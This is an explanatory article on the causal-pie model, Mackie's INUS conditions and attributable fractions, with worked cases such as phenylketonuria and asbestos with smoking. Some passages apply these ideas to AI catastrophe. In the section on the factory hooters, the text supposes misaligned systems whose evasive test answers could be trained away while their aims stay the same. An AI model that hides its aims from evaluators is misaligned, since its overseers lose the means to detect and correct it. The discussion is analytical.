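# Attributable fractions and the causal-pie model applied to AI catastrophe

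## Component causes, sufficient causes and the causal pie

Epidemiologists use the causal-pie model to explain how causes combine to produce disease. In the model, a case of disease occurs when a whole set of conditions is in place, none of which would have produced it alone. Kenneth Rothman, an American epidemiologist, published the model in 1976 in a paper called "Causes", and VanderWeele and Robins describe it as routine material in introductory epidemiology courses. Epidemiologists often give a cause an attributable fraction, which is the share of cases that would not have occurred within a stated period without that cause. Because the model allows one case to have many causes, the fractions for different causes can add up to well over 100%.

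People often claim that a single cause, such as misalignment or misuse, accounts for most of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. An AI catastrophe is an outcome, caused at least partly by AI, in which humanity is killed, permanently disempowered or harmed on a comparable scale.

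Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a system is misaligned and the safeguards around it (monitoring, limits on access, the means of shutting it down) are weak. On Rothman's model, the whole catastrophe is attributable to each of these causes, because removing either one would prevent it. The model therefore gives no basis for dividing the catastrophe between them, whether equally or by assigning ninety percent to misalignment because the misaligned system does the damage.

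### Rothman's pies

Phenylketonuria illustrates this structure. It is an inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly break down phenylalanine, an amino acid in most foods that contain protein. In a child who has the genes for it and eats an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up and damages the brain, causing intellectual disability. A child with the same genes can escape the damage by eating very little phenylalanine from soon after birth, so doctors treat the disease with a diet even though they usually describe it as genetic.

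Rothman defined a cause broadly, as an act, event or state of nature that "initiates or permits" a sequence of events ending in the effect, alone or together with other causes (quoted in Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019, *Educational note*). Because it includes the word "permits", the definition covers conditions that do not start the sequence, including absences. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a person who falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. They count among the causes the ice, the wind, the lack of a handrail and a head injury many years earlier that had upset the person's balance. Weak safeguards are a cause of a catastrophe in the same way that the missing handrail is a cause of the broken hip. The example also shows that the parts of one cause need not act at the same time, since the head injury may have come decades before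 the ice.

A component cause is a factor that helps produce an outcome only together with certain others. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of component causes that together produce the outcome, so if any one is missing, the rest are not enough. A necessary cause is a component cause that appears in every sufficient cause of the outcome. The genes for phenylketonuria and the ordinary diet are both component causes of the disability, and neither is sufficient, because a child with only one of them does not develop it.

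The model's nickname comes from a diagram in which each sufficient cause is a circle and each component is a slice of it. Rothman and Greenland draw three such circles for one imaginary person, all for the same disease, and a given component may appear in one, two or all three. The disease process begins as soon as any circle is complete, though symptoms may come much later. The width of a slice has no meaning. Readers used to pie charts tend to see a thick slice as a large share of the blame, which is the idea the diagram should dispel.

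The picture translates directly into logic. The outcome occurs if any pie is complete, and a pie is complete if all its slices are present:

outcome = (A and B and C) or (A and D and E) or (A and F and G)

Here A is a necessary cause, since it is in every bracket and the outcome cannot occur without it. B is a component cause and no more: without B the first pie fails, but the second and third may still be complete. For the disability of phenylketonuria there is, as far as anyone needs to know here, one pie:

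disability of phenylketonuria = genes and ordinary diet and U

U stands for all the other conditions that have to hold. Nearly every pie that an epidemiologist draws includes a U, and Rothman and Greenland say that most, and sometimes all, of the components of a biological cause are unknown. Smoking causes lung cancer, yet most smokers never develop it, so the pie must also include something about the people who do, such as their genes or earlier exposures. We can prevent a pie from being completed without knowing what is in U, because removing any one slice is enough. For example, doctors can prevent the damage from phenylketonuria by changing a child's diet, even if they don't know everything else that the damage requires.

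Whether a cause is necessary depends partly on how broadly one defines the outcome. Both the genes and the diet are necessary for the disability of phenylketonuria, but neither is necessary for intellectual disability in general, because many other pies (infections, injuries at birth, other genetic disorders) do not include them. The same goes for AI. Misalignment is a necessary cause of "takeover by a misaligned system", but this is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Misalignment is not a necessary cause of AI catastrophe in general if people can bring one about with a system that does exactly what they tell it to do.

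### Why a cause looks strong where its partners are common

Epidemiologists usually measure the strength of a cause by how much adding it to a population changes the frequency of the disease. Rothman and Greenland argue that this change depends largely on how common the factor's complementary causes (the other components needed to produce the disease) are in that population, rather than on the factor's own potency.

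Phenylketonuria shows why. Assume for simplicity that U is always present and that genes and diet occur independently of each other. A person with the genes develops the disability if, and only if, she also eats the ordinary diet. A person without the genes never does. So the difference that the genes make to a person's risk is

risk with the genes − risk without them = share of people on the ordinary diet − 0

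By the same argument, the difference the diet makes equals the share of people with the genes. Each factor's strength equals the prevalence of the other factor and does not depend on its own prevalence. The table below shows this for two imaginary countries.

| | People with the genes | People on the ordinary diet | Added risk from the genes | Added risk from the diet | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
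| First country | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 99 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points | 99 |
| Second country | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 percentage points | 99 percentage points | 99 |

A doctor in the first country would call the disease genetic, and a doctor in the second would call it a kind of food poisoning. The biology is the same in both countries, and removing either factor would prevent all 99 cases in each. The real world resembles the first country. Pearce and Vandenbroucke write that almost everybody eats a diet high in phenylalanine and few people have the genes, so genetics accounts for virtually all of the variation between people and diet for almost none, even though diet is the factor we can change.

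Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. Rothman and Greenland imagine a farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains. Only one develops yellow shanks, so he concludes that the trait is genetic. His neighbour keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn and the rest yellow. He concludes that the trait comes from the feed. Both farmers have observed correctly, but Rothman and Greenland write that there is "no reasonable way to allocate a portion" of the causation to genes or to feed.

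Strength can also change over time with no change in the mechanism. Suppose the first country starts to test every newborn and puts 95% of the affected children on the special diet. The added risk from the genes drops from 99 percentage points to about 5. The combination of the genes and phenylalanine is as harmful as before, but it now occurs in fewer children.

The two components of the AI catastrophe behave in the same way. If nearly every developer had weak safeguards, catastrophes would follow wherever a misaligned system appeared, and misalignment would look like the cause. If most powerful systems were misaligned but nearly all were tightly controlled, the rare lapse in control would look like the cause. An observer would not learn in either case how much each factor "really" contributes. Similarly, people say that the switch turned on the light. Rothman and Greenland point out that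 the wiring, the bulb and the power supply are just as much a part of the mechanism, and that people forget them because the switch is usually the last thing to change and the only thing anyone touches.

### Mackie's INUS condition

Eleven years before Rothman's paper, the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie worked out nearly the same structure while asking what people mean when they call one thing the cause of another. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) begins with a house fire that experts conclude was caused by an electrical short-circuit. They cannot mean that the short-circuit was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. They also cannot mean that it was sufficient, since there would have been no fire if nothing flammable had been nearby or if an automatic sprinkler had been in the right place.

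According to Mackie, saying that a short-circuit caused a fire means that it was an indispensable part of a larger condition that was enough for the fire, though fires can start in other ways. He called such a part an INUS condition, short for an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

| Letter | Adjective | In the house fire | In a causal pie |
|---|---|---|---|
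| I | Insufficient | The short-circuit alone starts no fire | One slice does not make a pie |
| N | Non-redundant | Inflammable material and the lack of a sprinkler start no fire without the short-circuit | A pie with a slice missing is incomplete |
| U | Unnecessary | An overturned stove could have started a fire | There are other pies |
| S | Sufficient | Short-circuit, material and lack of a sprinkler together start the fire | A complete pie produces the outcome |

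In 1965 the N in INUS stood for "necessary", and Mackie himself explained why that word is a little too strong. A lighted stove tipped over at the same spot could replace the short-circuit, with the material and the missing sprinkler as before. The short-circuit is therefore replaceable, but it is not redundant, because the rest of the condition would not cause a fire by itself. Pearce and Vandenbroucke use "non-redundant" when they note that Rothman's component causes correspond closely to Mackie's conditions.

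Mackie formally defines A as an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient for P by itself. In the pie model, A is a slice, X is the rest of its pie, and Y is all the other pies. If P is intellectual disability of any origin and A is the genes for phenylketonuria, then X is the ordinary diet and whatever else the damage requires, and Y is every route to disability that does not involve these genes. If P is only the disability caused by phenylketonuria, Y is empty. For such cases Mackie used the looser phrase "at least an INUS condition", which also covers factors that are necessary or sufficient.

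On Mackie's account, someone who says that A caused a particular event is usually claiming four things: that A is at least an INUS condition of events of that kind, that A was present, that the rest of its set was present, and that no sufficient set without A was complete at the time. The experts who blamed the short-circuit had to check all four, the last by tracing the course of the fire and ruling out other origins. All four claims can be made without specifying what X and Y contain, which Mackie compares to knowing that there is someone at the door without knowing who it is. Rothman's U likewise stands for component causes that have not been identified.

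Mackie also argued that any claim about "the" cause of something takes a background for granted, which he called the causal field, and that a cause is a difference within that field. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer at fifty and not before, the answer may be a dose of radiation. But if we ask why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, the answer can't be radiation, because they were all exposed to it. Similarly, a girl with phenylketonuria is disabled when her classmates are not because of her genes, since the children all eat much the same food. She is disabled when her younger brother, who has the same genes, is not because doctors tested him at birth and changed his diet. If we ask why one misaligned system caused a disaster when a dozen similar ones did not, we will likewise end up talking about safeguards, since all the systems were misaligned.

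### The factory hooters

Nothing said so far guarantees that a member of a sufficient set is a cause. Mackie conceded in 1965 that if A and P each have a necessary and sufficient condition, and A is at least an INUS condition of P, then P is at least an INUS condition of A. By that standard alone, the fire would count as a cause of the short-circuit just as much as the short-circuit counts as a cause of the fire. In *The Cement of the Universe* (1974) he discussed a harder case, in which the order of events does not help to identify the cause.

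Every working day at five o'clock, factory hooters sound in Manchester, and shortly afterwards workers in London, two hundred miles away, go home. Both events depend on the time, and the hooters do not cause the Londoners to leave. But in a few steps one can build a sufficient set for the Londoners' departure that includes the hooters.

The sounding of the Manchester hooters counts as an INUS condition of the London workers leaving, even though it has no effect on them. The hooters sound if it is five o'clock and they are in working order, or if something else sets them off, such as a fire drill. The London workers leave if it is five o'clock and their factories are running a normal day. Three conditions are therefore jointly sufficient for the London workers to leave: the Manchester hooters are sounding, nothing other than the time has set them off, and the London factories are running a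 normal day. The first two imply that it is five o'clock, and with the third they imply that the London workers leave. The set is also minimal, because without the first condition it need not be five o'clock, without the second the hooters might be sounding for a drill at three in the afternoon, and without the third the Londoners might be on holiday.

Mackie required more of a cause than membership of such a set. Ennis (2022), in *Mackie's Singular Causality and Linked Overdetermination*, quotes the requirement from the 1974 book: X has to be "necessary in the circumstances for and causally prior to" Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes the same idea as a cause that makes the difference against a background. If the Manchester hooters were disconnected one afternoon and the clocks left alone, the Londoners would still go home at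 five, but they might not if the London clocks were stopped. The test has to involve interfering with the hooters themselves. If one merely reasons that silence in Manchester would mean it was not yet five, it follows that the Londoners would not yet have left, and the hooters seem to matter.

Some philosophers think one can rule out the hooters as a cause without appealing to what would have happened otherwise. In *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, Baumgartner defends accounts of causation that rest on regularities alone, and he argues that most objections to them apply only to crude versions. A stricter account could strike the hooters from the list of sufficient sets and lose nothing, because whenever their set is complete, the set "five o'clock and a normal day in London" is complete too. The London set can't be struck in the same way, because on a day when the Manchester hooters are broken,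 it still explains the Londoners' departure and the set with the hooters does not. This solves the example, but it requires a full and correct list of the sufficient sets, which hardly anyone in medicine has.

In practice, epidemiologists define causes counterfactually. Rothman and Greenland define the cause of a case of disease as something that preceded it and without which, other conditions being fixed, the case would not have occurred or would have occurred later. Removing a slice of a pie would therefore change the outcome, provided that no other pie is complete without that slice. Even a reliable sign is not a slice if it only accompanies the causes. For example, infants with untreated phenylketonuria often have a musty smell, caused by by-products of phenylalanine, which can precede the disability by years, but getting rid of the smell would not prevent the disability. Likewise, if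 evaluators found that misaligned AI systems tend to answer certain test questions evasively, evasive answers could be an excellent warning sign without being a component cause of catastrophe. Training a system to stop answering evasively, without changing its aims, would remove the warning sign without reducing the risk.

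## How an attributable fraction is calculated and why fractions can sum past 100%

The causal-pie model gives no way to divide one case of disease among the causes that produced it together, yet epidemiologists publish a percentage for each cause all the time. They can do so because the percentage answers a different question. It compares the risk that people run now with the risk they would run if one factor were absent and everything else stayed the same:

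attributable fraction = (risk now − risk without the factor) / risk now

Suppose that 14 in every 1,000 people develop a disease within ten years, and that only 10 would develop it without a given factor. The attributable fraction is 4/14, or about 29%. The fraction depends on the length of the period. Lee and Wu (2023) point out in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* that if smokers and non-smokers are followed until all of them have died, the share of deaths attributable to smoking is zero.

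In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) call this quantity the excess fraction. They distinguish it from the etiologic fraction, the share of cases in which the factor was part of the sufficient cause that produced the disease, even if another sufficient cause would have produced the disease later.

### Levin's formula

Nobody can observe the risk a population would have had without a factor, so researchers usually substitute the risk among people who do not have it. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) defines the fraction this way. In 1953 Morton Levin published a formula that needs only two numbers: p, the share of the population exposed to the factor, and RR, the relative risk (the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people).

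Call the risk among unexposed people r. Exposed people then have a risk of RR × r, and the average risk in the population is

(1 − p) × r + p × RR × r = r × (1 + p(RR − 1))

Without the exposure, everyone's risk would be r. Subtracting r from the average and dividing by the average gives Levin's formula, in which r cancels out:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

If 20% of 100,000 people are exposed to something that triples a 1% risk, the 80,000 unexposed people produce 800 cases and the 20,000 exposed people produce 600, for a total of 1,400. Without the exposure there would have been 1,000 cases, so 400 of the 1,400, or 28.6%, are attributable to it. The formula gives the same result (0.4/1.4). The other 200 cases among exposed people would have happened anyway.

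Levin's formula fails when exposed and unexposed people differ in some other way that affects their risk, which epidemiologists call confounding. If smokers also drink more, for example, part of their extra risk comes from alcohol. Researchers usually correct the relative risk for such differences, but Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, warn that putting a corrected relative risk into Levin's formula can still give the wrong fraction. Miettinen's formula, which multiplies the share of *cases* who were exposed by (RR − 1)/RR, works with a corrected relative risk. In the earlier example it gives 600/1,400 × 2/3, again 28.6%.

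Removing either the genes or the ordinary diet reduces the risk of phenylketonuria to zero, so by definition each has an attributable fraction of 100%. This is true in both of the imaginary countries described earlier, no matter how much the added risk from each factor differs between them.

### One pie with many slices

Those two fractions correctly sum to 200%. If a disease has only one causal pie, every slice is a necessary cause, so removing any one of them reduces the risk to zero. Each slice therefore has an attributable fraction of 100%, and the fractions for a pie with n slices sum to n × 100%.

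The number of causes, n, depends partly on how finely the analyst divides them. If an AI catastrophe requires both a misaligned system and weak safeguards, each has an attributable fraction of 100%, for a total of 200%. Suppose that monitoring, limits on access and a working shutdown would each have been enough to stop the system, so that all three had to fail. An analyst who lists the three failures separately gets four fractions of 100%, for a total of 400%, although the catastrophe is the same. A high total may therefore reflect only how detailed the list of causes is.

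### Counting critical components

Most diseases have several causal pies, so some factors matter in some cases and not in others. The sum of the attributable fractions still has a simple meaning. A factor is critical to a case if removing it alone would have averted the case. Let c(i, j) be 1 if factor j is critical to case i and 0 otherwise.

Assume that no factor prevents the disease in anyone. Removing factor j then creates no new cases and averts exactly those to which it was critical. With N cases in all,

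attributable fraction of factor j = (sum of c(i, j) over all cases) / N

Add these fractions up over all the factors on the list. The total counts every critical component of every case once and divides by the number of cases, so

sum of the attributable fractions = average number of listed critical components per case

A sum of 200% means that the average case had two listed components, either of which, if removed, would have averted it.

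For example, Lee and Wu examined two exposures, smoking and chewing betel quid (a preparation of areca nut), in deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan. They estimated the share of those deaths that came from pies containing one exposure, both or neither. Multiplying each share by the number of critical exposures gives the last column.

| What the deaths required | Share of deaths | Critical exposures per death | Contribution to the sum |
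|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking but not betel | 19.7% | 1 | 19.7% |
| Betel but not smoking | 18.5% | 1 | 18.5% |
| Smoking and betel | 27.1% | 2 | 54.2% |
| Neither | 34.7% | 0 | 0% |
| All deaths | 100% | 0.924 on average | 92.4% |

The attributable fraction is 46.8% for smoking (19.7% + 27.1%) and 45.6% for betel (18.5% + 27.1%). These sum to 92.4%, but the remaining 7.6% is not the share of deaths due to other causes, because the sum counts more than a quarter of the deaths twice and leaves out more than a third. A sum at or below 100% is therefore no evidence that the causes act separately.

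A sum can also be low because some cases have redundant causes. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, describe people who acquire all the components of two sufficient causes, so that they would have become ill even if one of the two had been incomplete. If the two pies share no component, removing any single component would not have prevented the illness. Such a case adds nothing to any attributable fraction, even when every one of its causes is on the list.

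The assumption that no factor is preventive also matters, because the attributable fraction measures only the net effect of a factor that harms some people and protects others. *Unraveling Causality*, an article on epidemiologic methods, describes a hypothetical cohort in which about 42% of the people who fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. The attributable fraction is only 8.5%, because the exposure also protected many people who would otherwise have fallen ill.

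### Which factor goes first

Rowe, Powell and Flanders explained in *Why Population Attributable Fractions Can Sum to More Than One* (2004) that each fraction is calculated as if its own factor were removed first, while all the others are still in place. If removing either of two risk factors would keep someone from getting the disease, that person can be counted under both, as Mason and Tu argued in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (2008).

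Statistical adjustment does not reliably remove the overlap. Mason and Tu cite work by Coughlin and colleagues on two risk factors for childhood astrocytoma, a brain tumour. After adjusting each factor for the other, Coughlin and colleagues found an attributable fraction of 55.8% for birthweight and 52.1% for the mother's consumption of processed meat. These sum to 107.9%, but the joint fraction for the two factors was only 79.1%. If both associations are causal and neither factor is protective, at least 28.8% of the cases (the difference) needed both factors.

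The figure of 79.1% is a joint attributable fraction, which compares the risk now with the risk if all the listed factors were gone at once:

joint fraction = (risk now − risk with none of the factors) / risk now

The fraction attributable to all the factors combined cannot exceed 100%, because the risk without them cannot be less than zero and each case can be averted only once. For the oral-cancer deaths, the combined fraction is 65.3%, because the other 34.7% required neither exposure.

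One can also remove the factors one at a time and count the additional cases each removal averts. The resulting shares add up to the joint fraction, but each factor's share depends on the order. Removing the dietary cause of phenylketonuria first would avert every case, so diet would get 100% and the genes nothing. If the genetic cause were removed first, the genes would get 100%. Mason and Tu cite a less extreme example from the statisticians Eide and Gefeller. The attributable fraction for chronic cough was 41.2% for smoking and 51.2% for smoking and occupational dust together, so dust gets 10% if it is removed second.

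Eide and Gefeller proposed calculating each factor's share for every possible order of removal and taking the average. The averages always sum to the joint fraction, and for phenylketonuria they are 50% for the genes and 50% for the diet. However, they depend on how the causes are divided. For the AI catastrophe with two causes, misalignment gets 50%. If the weak safeguards are counted as three separate failures, it gets 25%, although removing misalignment would prevent the whole catastrophe in both cases. Rowe and colleagues also objected that averages of this kind "do not represent realistic scenarios", because they assume that one factor disappears completely while the others do not change.

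### The shortcut for a joint fraction

Calculating a joint fraction properly requires data on how many people have each combination of factors and how much risk each combination carries. Researchers who have only the separate fractions often use a shortcut:

joint fraction = 1 − (1 − first fraction) × (1 − second fraction) × ...

The Pardee Center's *Multiple Risk Factors* explains the reasoning behind the shortcut. One minus a fraction is the share of the disease not attributable to that factor, and multiplying these shares gives the share not attributable to any of them. Lee and Wu apply the shortcut to deaths from oesophageal cancer worldwide, using fractions from the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international effort to estimate what people die of and why. The fractions are 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass index and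 7.3% for chewing tobacco, which sum to 115.8%. The share of deaths not attributable to any of the five factors is 0.609 × 0.682 × 0.810 × 0.814 × 0.927, or about 25.4%, so the joint fraction is 74.6%.

That result requires the exposures to be independent in the population, so that smokers are as likely as nonsmokers to drink heavily. Their relative risks must also multiply, so that an exposure that doubles the risk and one that triples it together raise it sixfold.

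Erren and Morfeld imagined a population in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both, so the exposures are not independent. Removing both exposures would avert 44.4% of cases. They used Levin's formula for each exposure and got 16.7% and 37.5%. Neither the sum of these fractions (54.2%) nor the shortcut of combining them as if the exposures were independent (47.9%) matched the true figure. They concluded that fractions do not add up even when exposures never coincide.

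The example does not support that conclusion. People without the first exposure include those with the second, whose risk is three times as high, so the comparison is confounded and Levin's formula does not apply. Counting the cases directly gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which sum to 44.4%. Applying the shortcut to the correct fractions gives 40.7%, which is too low because the shortcut assumes an overlap that the population does not have. Adding the fractions is correct when no case has more than one critical component.

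*Quantifying the fatal and non-fatal burden of disease*, part of the 2023 round of the same global study, still uses this shortcut to combine three measures of poor growth in children: height for age, weight for age and weight for height. All three are calculated from the same child's height, weight and age, so they are unlikely to be independent.

### Fractions for whole pies

An attributable fraction can also be calculated for a whole pie instead of a single component. VanderWeele (2010), in *Attributable Fractions for Sufficient Cause Interactions*, works out two versions: the share of disease due to a given sufficient cause, and the share that would disappear if that sufficient cause were removed. The paper compares its interpretation with a 2006 proposal by Hoffmann and colleagues.

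The shares of deaths that would be averted by blocking each whole pie, unlike the shares for components, cannot sum to more than 100%. Suppose a drug blocked the joint action of smoking and betel but not the effects of either alone. It would avert a death only if no other pie was complete. Each death therefore counts toward the share of at most one pie, though it can count toward the shares of several slices of that pie. If we instead assign each case to the pie that produced it, the shares sum to exactly 100%.

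The first four percentages in the oral-cancer table are what Lee and Wu call causal-pie weights. They add up to 100% because they sort the deaths by the set of causes that produced them. Lee and Wu acknowledge that the model specifies which exposures take part in an interaction "but not their relative contributions". They also warn that a successful programme against areca nut should reduce deaths by 45.6%, not by the 18.5% that the table gives for betel alone.

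Whole-pie fractions are much harder to estimate. According to VanderWeele, the share of cases that would disappear can be calculated exactly if no factor is preventive, but the share actually due to a pie can only be given a lower bound. This is because different sets of pies can produce the same disease rates. Lee (2017), in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, similarly describes estimating these interactions as mathematically impossible and offers upper and lower limits.

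Lee and Wu can calculate single numbers only by making further assumptions. They assume that the absence of an exposure never helps cause the disease, that a given kind of pie is completed at the same rate in everyone who has the relevant exposures, that no two pies are completed at the same instant, and that exposures and disease rates stay constant over the study period. For the oesophageal cancers, they also assume the two conditions of the shortcut. They concede that all six assumptions are difficult to check.

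### The dispute over sums above 100%

Epidemiologists disagree about whether a total such as 115.8% is a defect. Lee and Wu think it is, objecting that it is far above the theoretical maximum and leaves no room for other factors. In *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure*, Fuchs and Berger (2004) likewise object that the usual fractions do not represent the proportion of cases each exposure caused, and they discuss alternative measures.

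Fuchs and Berger are right that an attributable fraction is not a share of causation. The complaint that such fractions leave no room for other factors is weaker, because in Lee and Wu's calculation 25.4% of the oesophageal-cancer deaths involved none of the five exposures, even though the five fractions summed to 115.8%. Readers could misread Lee and Wu's weights in the opposite direction and underestimate an exposure's effect. Smoking alone gets 16.3%, and someone looking for "the share due to smoking" would probably stop there. But ending smoking would avert 39.1% of the deaths, which is the sum of that 16.3% and the weights of all fifteen interactions that include smoking. Lee and Wu did not observe these interactions but used the shortcut to calculate their weights from the five original fractions.

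Levine, by contrast, notes that fractions calculated one factor at a time will usually sum to more than 100%, and she agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that dividing causation among forces that act together is meaningless. The size of a fraction also depends partly on how broadly one defines the exposure. In her example, researchers had found that the major known risk factors for breast cancer had a fraction of about 25%, and some people took this to mean that the other 75% of the disease was unexplained. But if "being over fifteen" counted as a risk factor, Levine writes, its fraction could be 100%, and nobody would have learned anything about the cause.

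Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, traces the same mistake through several well-known publications. In 1981 the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States, with tobacco at 30%, diet at 35% and smaller figures for the rest. The best estimates sum to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that cancers could have several causes and wrote that they hoped no one would make the mistake of adding the figures together, but people did. Peto reprinted the table in 1985 with almost the same numbers and a new line at the bottom that gave the total as "200 or more". He explained in a footnote that one cancer may have two or more causes and that the listed figures came to about 100% by coincidence.

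Krieger's second example is a 2015 paper by Tomasetti and Vogelstein, which linked cancer to random errors in dividing stem cells. They found that the number of stem-cell divisions in a tissue explained 65% of the variation in cancer risk between tissues, and they concluded that only a third was attributable to environment or inheritance. Krieger quotes a reply by Weinberg and Zaykin, who imagine exposing the whole country to a chemical that doubles the rate of every cancer. Half of all cancers would then be attributable to the chemical, but cell division would still "explain" 65% of the variation because the ratios between tissues' cancer rates would not change. The two percentages measure different things, so neither limits the other.

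When several causes contribute to an outcome, their fractions need not sum to any particular total. Krieger overstates this when she writes that they must sum to more than 100%, since the oral-cancer fractions come to 92.4% although the causes plainly act together. Her objection to forcing fractions to sum to 100% still holds. County Health Rankings, an American project that compares the health of counties, assigns 40% of health to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. If either a higher income or quitting smoking would have prevented a particular death, a fixed total lets that death count fully under only one heading, and the other heading then understates what a programme could achieve. In the same way, someone who assigns misalignment 70% of the risk of AI catastrophe may conclude that better safeguards could remove at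 most 30%, when they might remove nearly all of it.

Before anyone uses a fraction to set priorities, Levine would also require a specific intervention that lowers the risk of exposed people to that of unexposed people and changes nothing else. Gene therapy, liposuction, and changes in eating and exercise might all reduce obesity, she writes, but they would have very different effects on deaths, and the attributable fraction for obesity may not match any of them. Krieger describes a study that started from an intervention. It estimated that a $15 minimum wage in New York City could have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths, or 4% to 8% of the total. The researchers did not have to decide what share of those deaths was due to poverty and what share to smoking, diet or medical care.

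## Smoking and asbestos as a worked case

Lung cancer among insulation workers is one of the best-studied examples of two causes acting together, because researchers have measured death rates for smoking alone, asbestos exposure alone, both, and neither. Asbestos is a group of mineral fibres that builders used for decades to insulate pipes and boilers. People who breathe in the fibres may develop lung cancer twenty or more years later.

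By 1979 researchers knew that insulation work was dangerous. Selikoff, Hammond and Seidman, in *Mortality Experience of Insulation Workers in the United States and Canada, 1943-1976*, followed 632 insulation workers from New York and New Jersey. Ninety-three died of lung cancer, compared with about 13 expected from the death rates of white American men. That comparison could not separate the effect of asbestos from that of smoking. For a larger study, they enrolled all 17,800 men who belonged to the insulation workers' union in the United States and Canada on 1 January 1967 and tracked deaths until the end of 1976. Most of the men answered a questionnaire that covered smoking. The researchers estimated that insulation workers had breathed air with an average of 4 to 12 asbestos fibres per millilitre.

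*Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates* (Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman, 1979) then compared the insulation workers with men who had not worked with asbestos, and divided both groups by smoking history. VCU's *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking and/or Occupational Exposure* reprints the results, which are age-adjusted lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years (a man-year is one man followed for one year).

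| | Never smoked | Smoked |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos | 11 | 123 |
| Asbestos | 58 | 602 |

For the men with both exposures, the attributable fractions are

smoking: (602 − 58) / 602 = 90%

asbestos: (602 − 123) / 602 = 80%

both together: (602 − 11) / 602 = 98%

The separate fractions sum to 170%. Splitting the 602 deaths by which exposures they required shows where the extra 72 percentage points come from.

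| What the deaths required | Calculation | Deaths | Averted without smoking | Averted without asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Asbestos but not smoking | 58 − 11 | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| Smoking but not asbestos | 123 − 11 | 112 | 112 | 0 |
| Both | 602 − 11 − 47 − 112 | 432 | 432 | 432 |
| Total | | 602 | 544 | 479 |

The 432 deaths that needed both exposures are counted in both of the last two columns, so those columns add up to 1,023, which is 432 more than the 591 deaths that would not have happened if the men had neither smoked nor worked with asbestos. Dividing 1,023 by the 602 deaths gives an average of 1.7 critical exposures per death.

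Klebe, Leigh and colleagues (2019) write in *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* that nobody can apportion this joint effect between the two carcinogens. This affects compensation, since many people who sue over asbestos also smoked.

The 58 is the least certain of the four rates. Muscat (1995) lists 276 lung-cancer cases among the asbestos workers in this study, and apparently only four were men who had never smoked. With so few deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 150 because of chance alone. Smoking's fraction would then be between 75% and 97%, and between about 340 and 475 deaths would have needed both exposures. Even 340 is more than half of the 602 deaths.

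Some experts did treat the percentages as shares of a fixed total. In 1977 the epidemiologist Cole estimated that work caused less than 15% of cancers in American men, partly on the grounds that lung cancer was "90% cigarette-smoking-induced". In *Estimates of the Fraction of Cancer in the United States*, a report by three federal health institutes, Bridbord, Decoufle and colleagues (1978) objected that Cole assumed a cancer related to smoking could not also be related to work. Among the insulation workers, smoking's fraction is also 90%, but asbestos's is 80%, not 10%. Cole was writing about the whole country, where asbestos's fraction would be much lower because most people never worked with it, but subtracting smoking's 90% from 100% doesn't show how much lower.

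### Later studies with a smaller overlap

Later researchers have usually found a weaker joint effect. In *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues (2015) pooled seven cohort studies, which follow people over time, and ten case-control studies, which compare people with and without the disease. Compared with people exposed to neither, the relative risks in the cohort studies were 2.72 for asbestos alone, 6.42 for smoking alone and 8.90 for both. The corresponding odds ratios in the case-control studies were 1.70, 5.65 and 8.70, which are close to relative risks because lung cancer is rare.

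One of the seven cohort studies is a follow-up of North American insulators by Markowitz and colleagues (2013), which Klebe and colleagues summarise. It separated men who had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by asbestos, from men whose chest X-rays showed no sign of it. Among men without asbestosis, the relative risks were 3.6 for asbestos alone, 10.3 for smoking alone and 14.4 for both. Among men with asbestosis, they were 7.4 for non-smokers and 36.8 for smokers.

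The calculation used for the 602 deaths gives the following percentages for people with both exposures.

| Data | Asbestos | Smoking | Sum | Joint fraction | Needed both | Needed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | 79.6% | 90.4% | 169.9% | 98.2% | 71.8% | 1.8% |
| Markowitz and colleagues, asbestosis | 72.0% | 79.9% | 151.9% | 97.3% | 54.6% | 2.7% |
| Ngamwong and colleagues, case-control | 35.1% | 80.5% | 115.5% | 88.5% | 27.0% | 11.5% |
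| Markowitz and colleagues, no asbestosis | 28.5% | 75.0% | 103.5% | 93.1% | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| Ngamwong and colleagues, cohort | 27.9% | 69.4% | 97.3% | 88.8% | 8.5% | 11.2% |

In the last row, as with smoking and betel quid in Taiwan, the fractions sum to less than 100% yet count some cases twice (here 8.5%). With two exposures,

sum = 100% + share that needed both − share that needed neither

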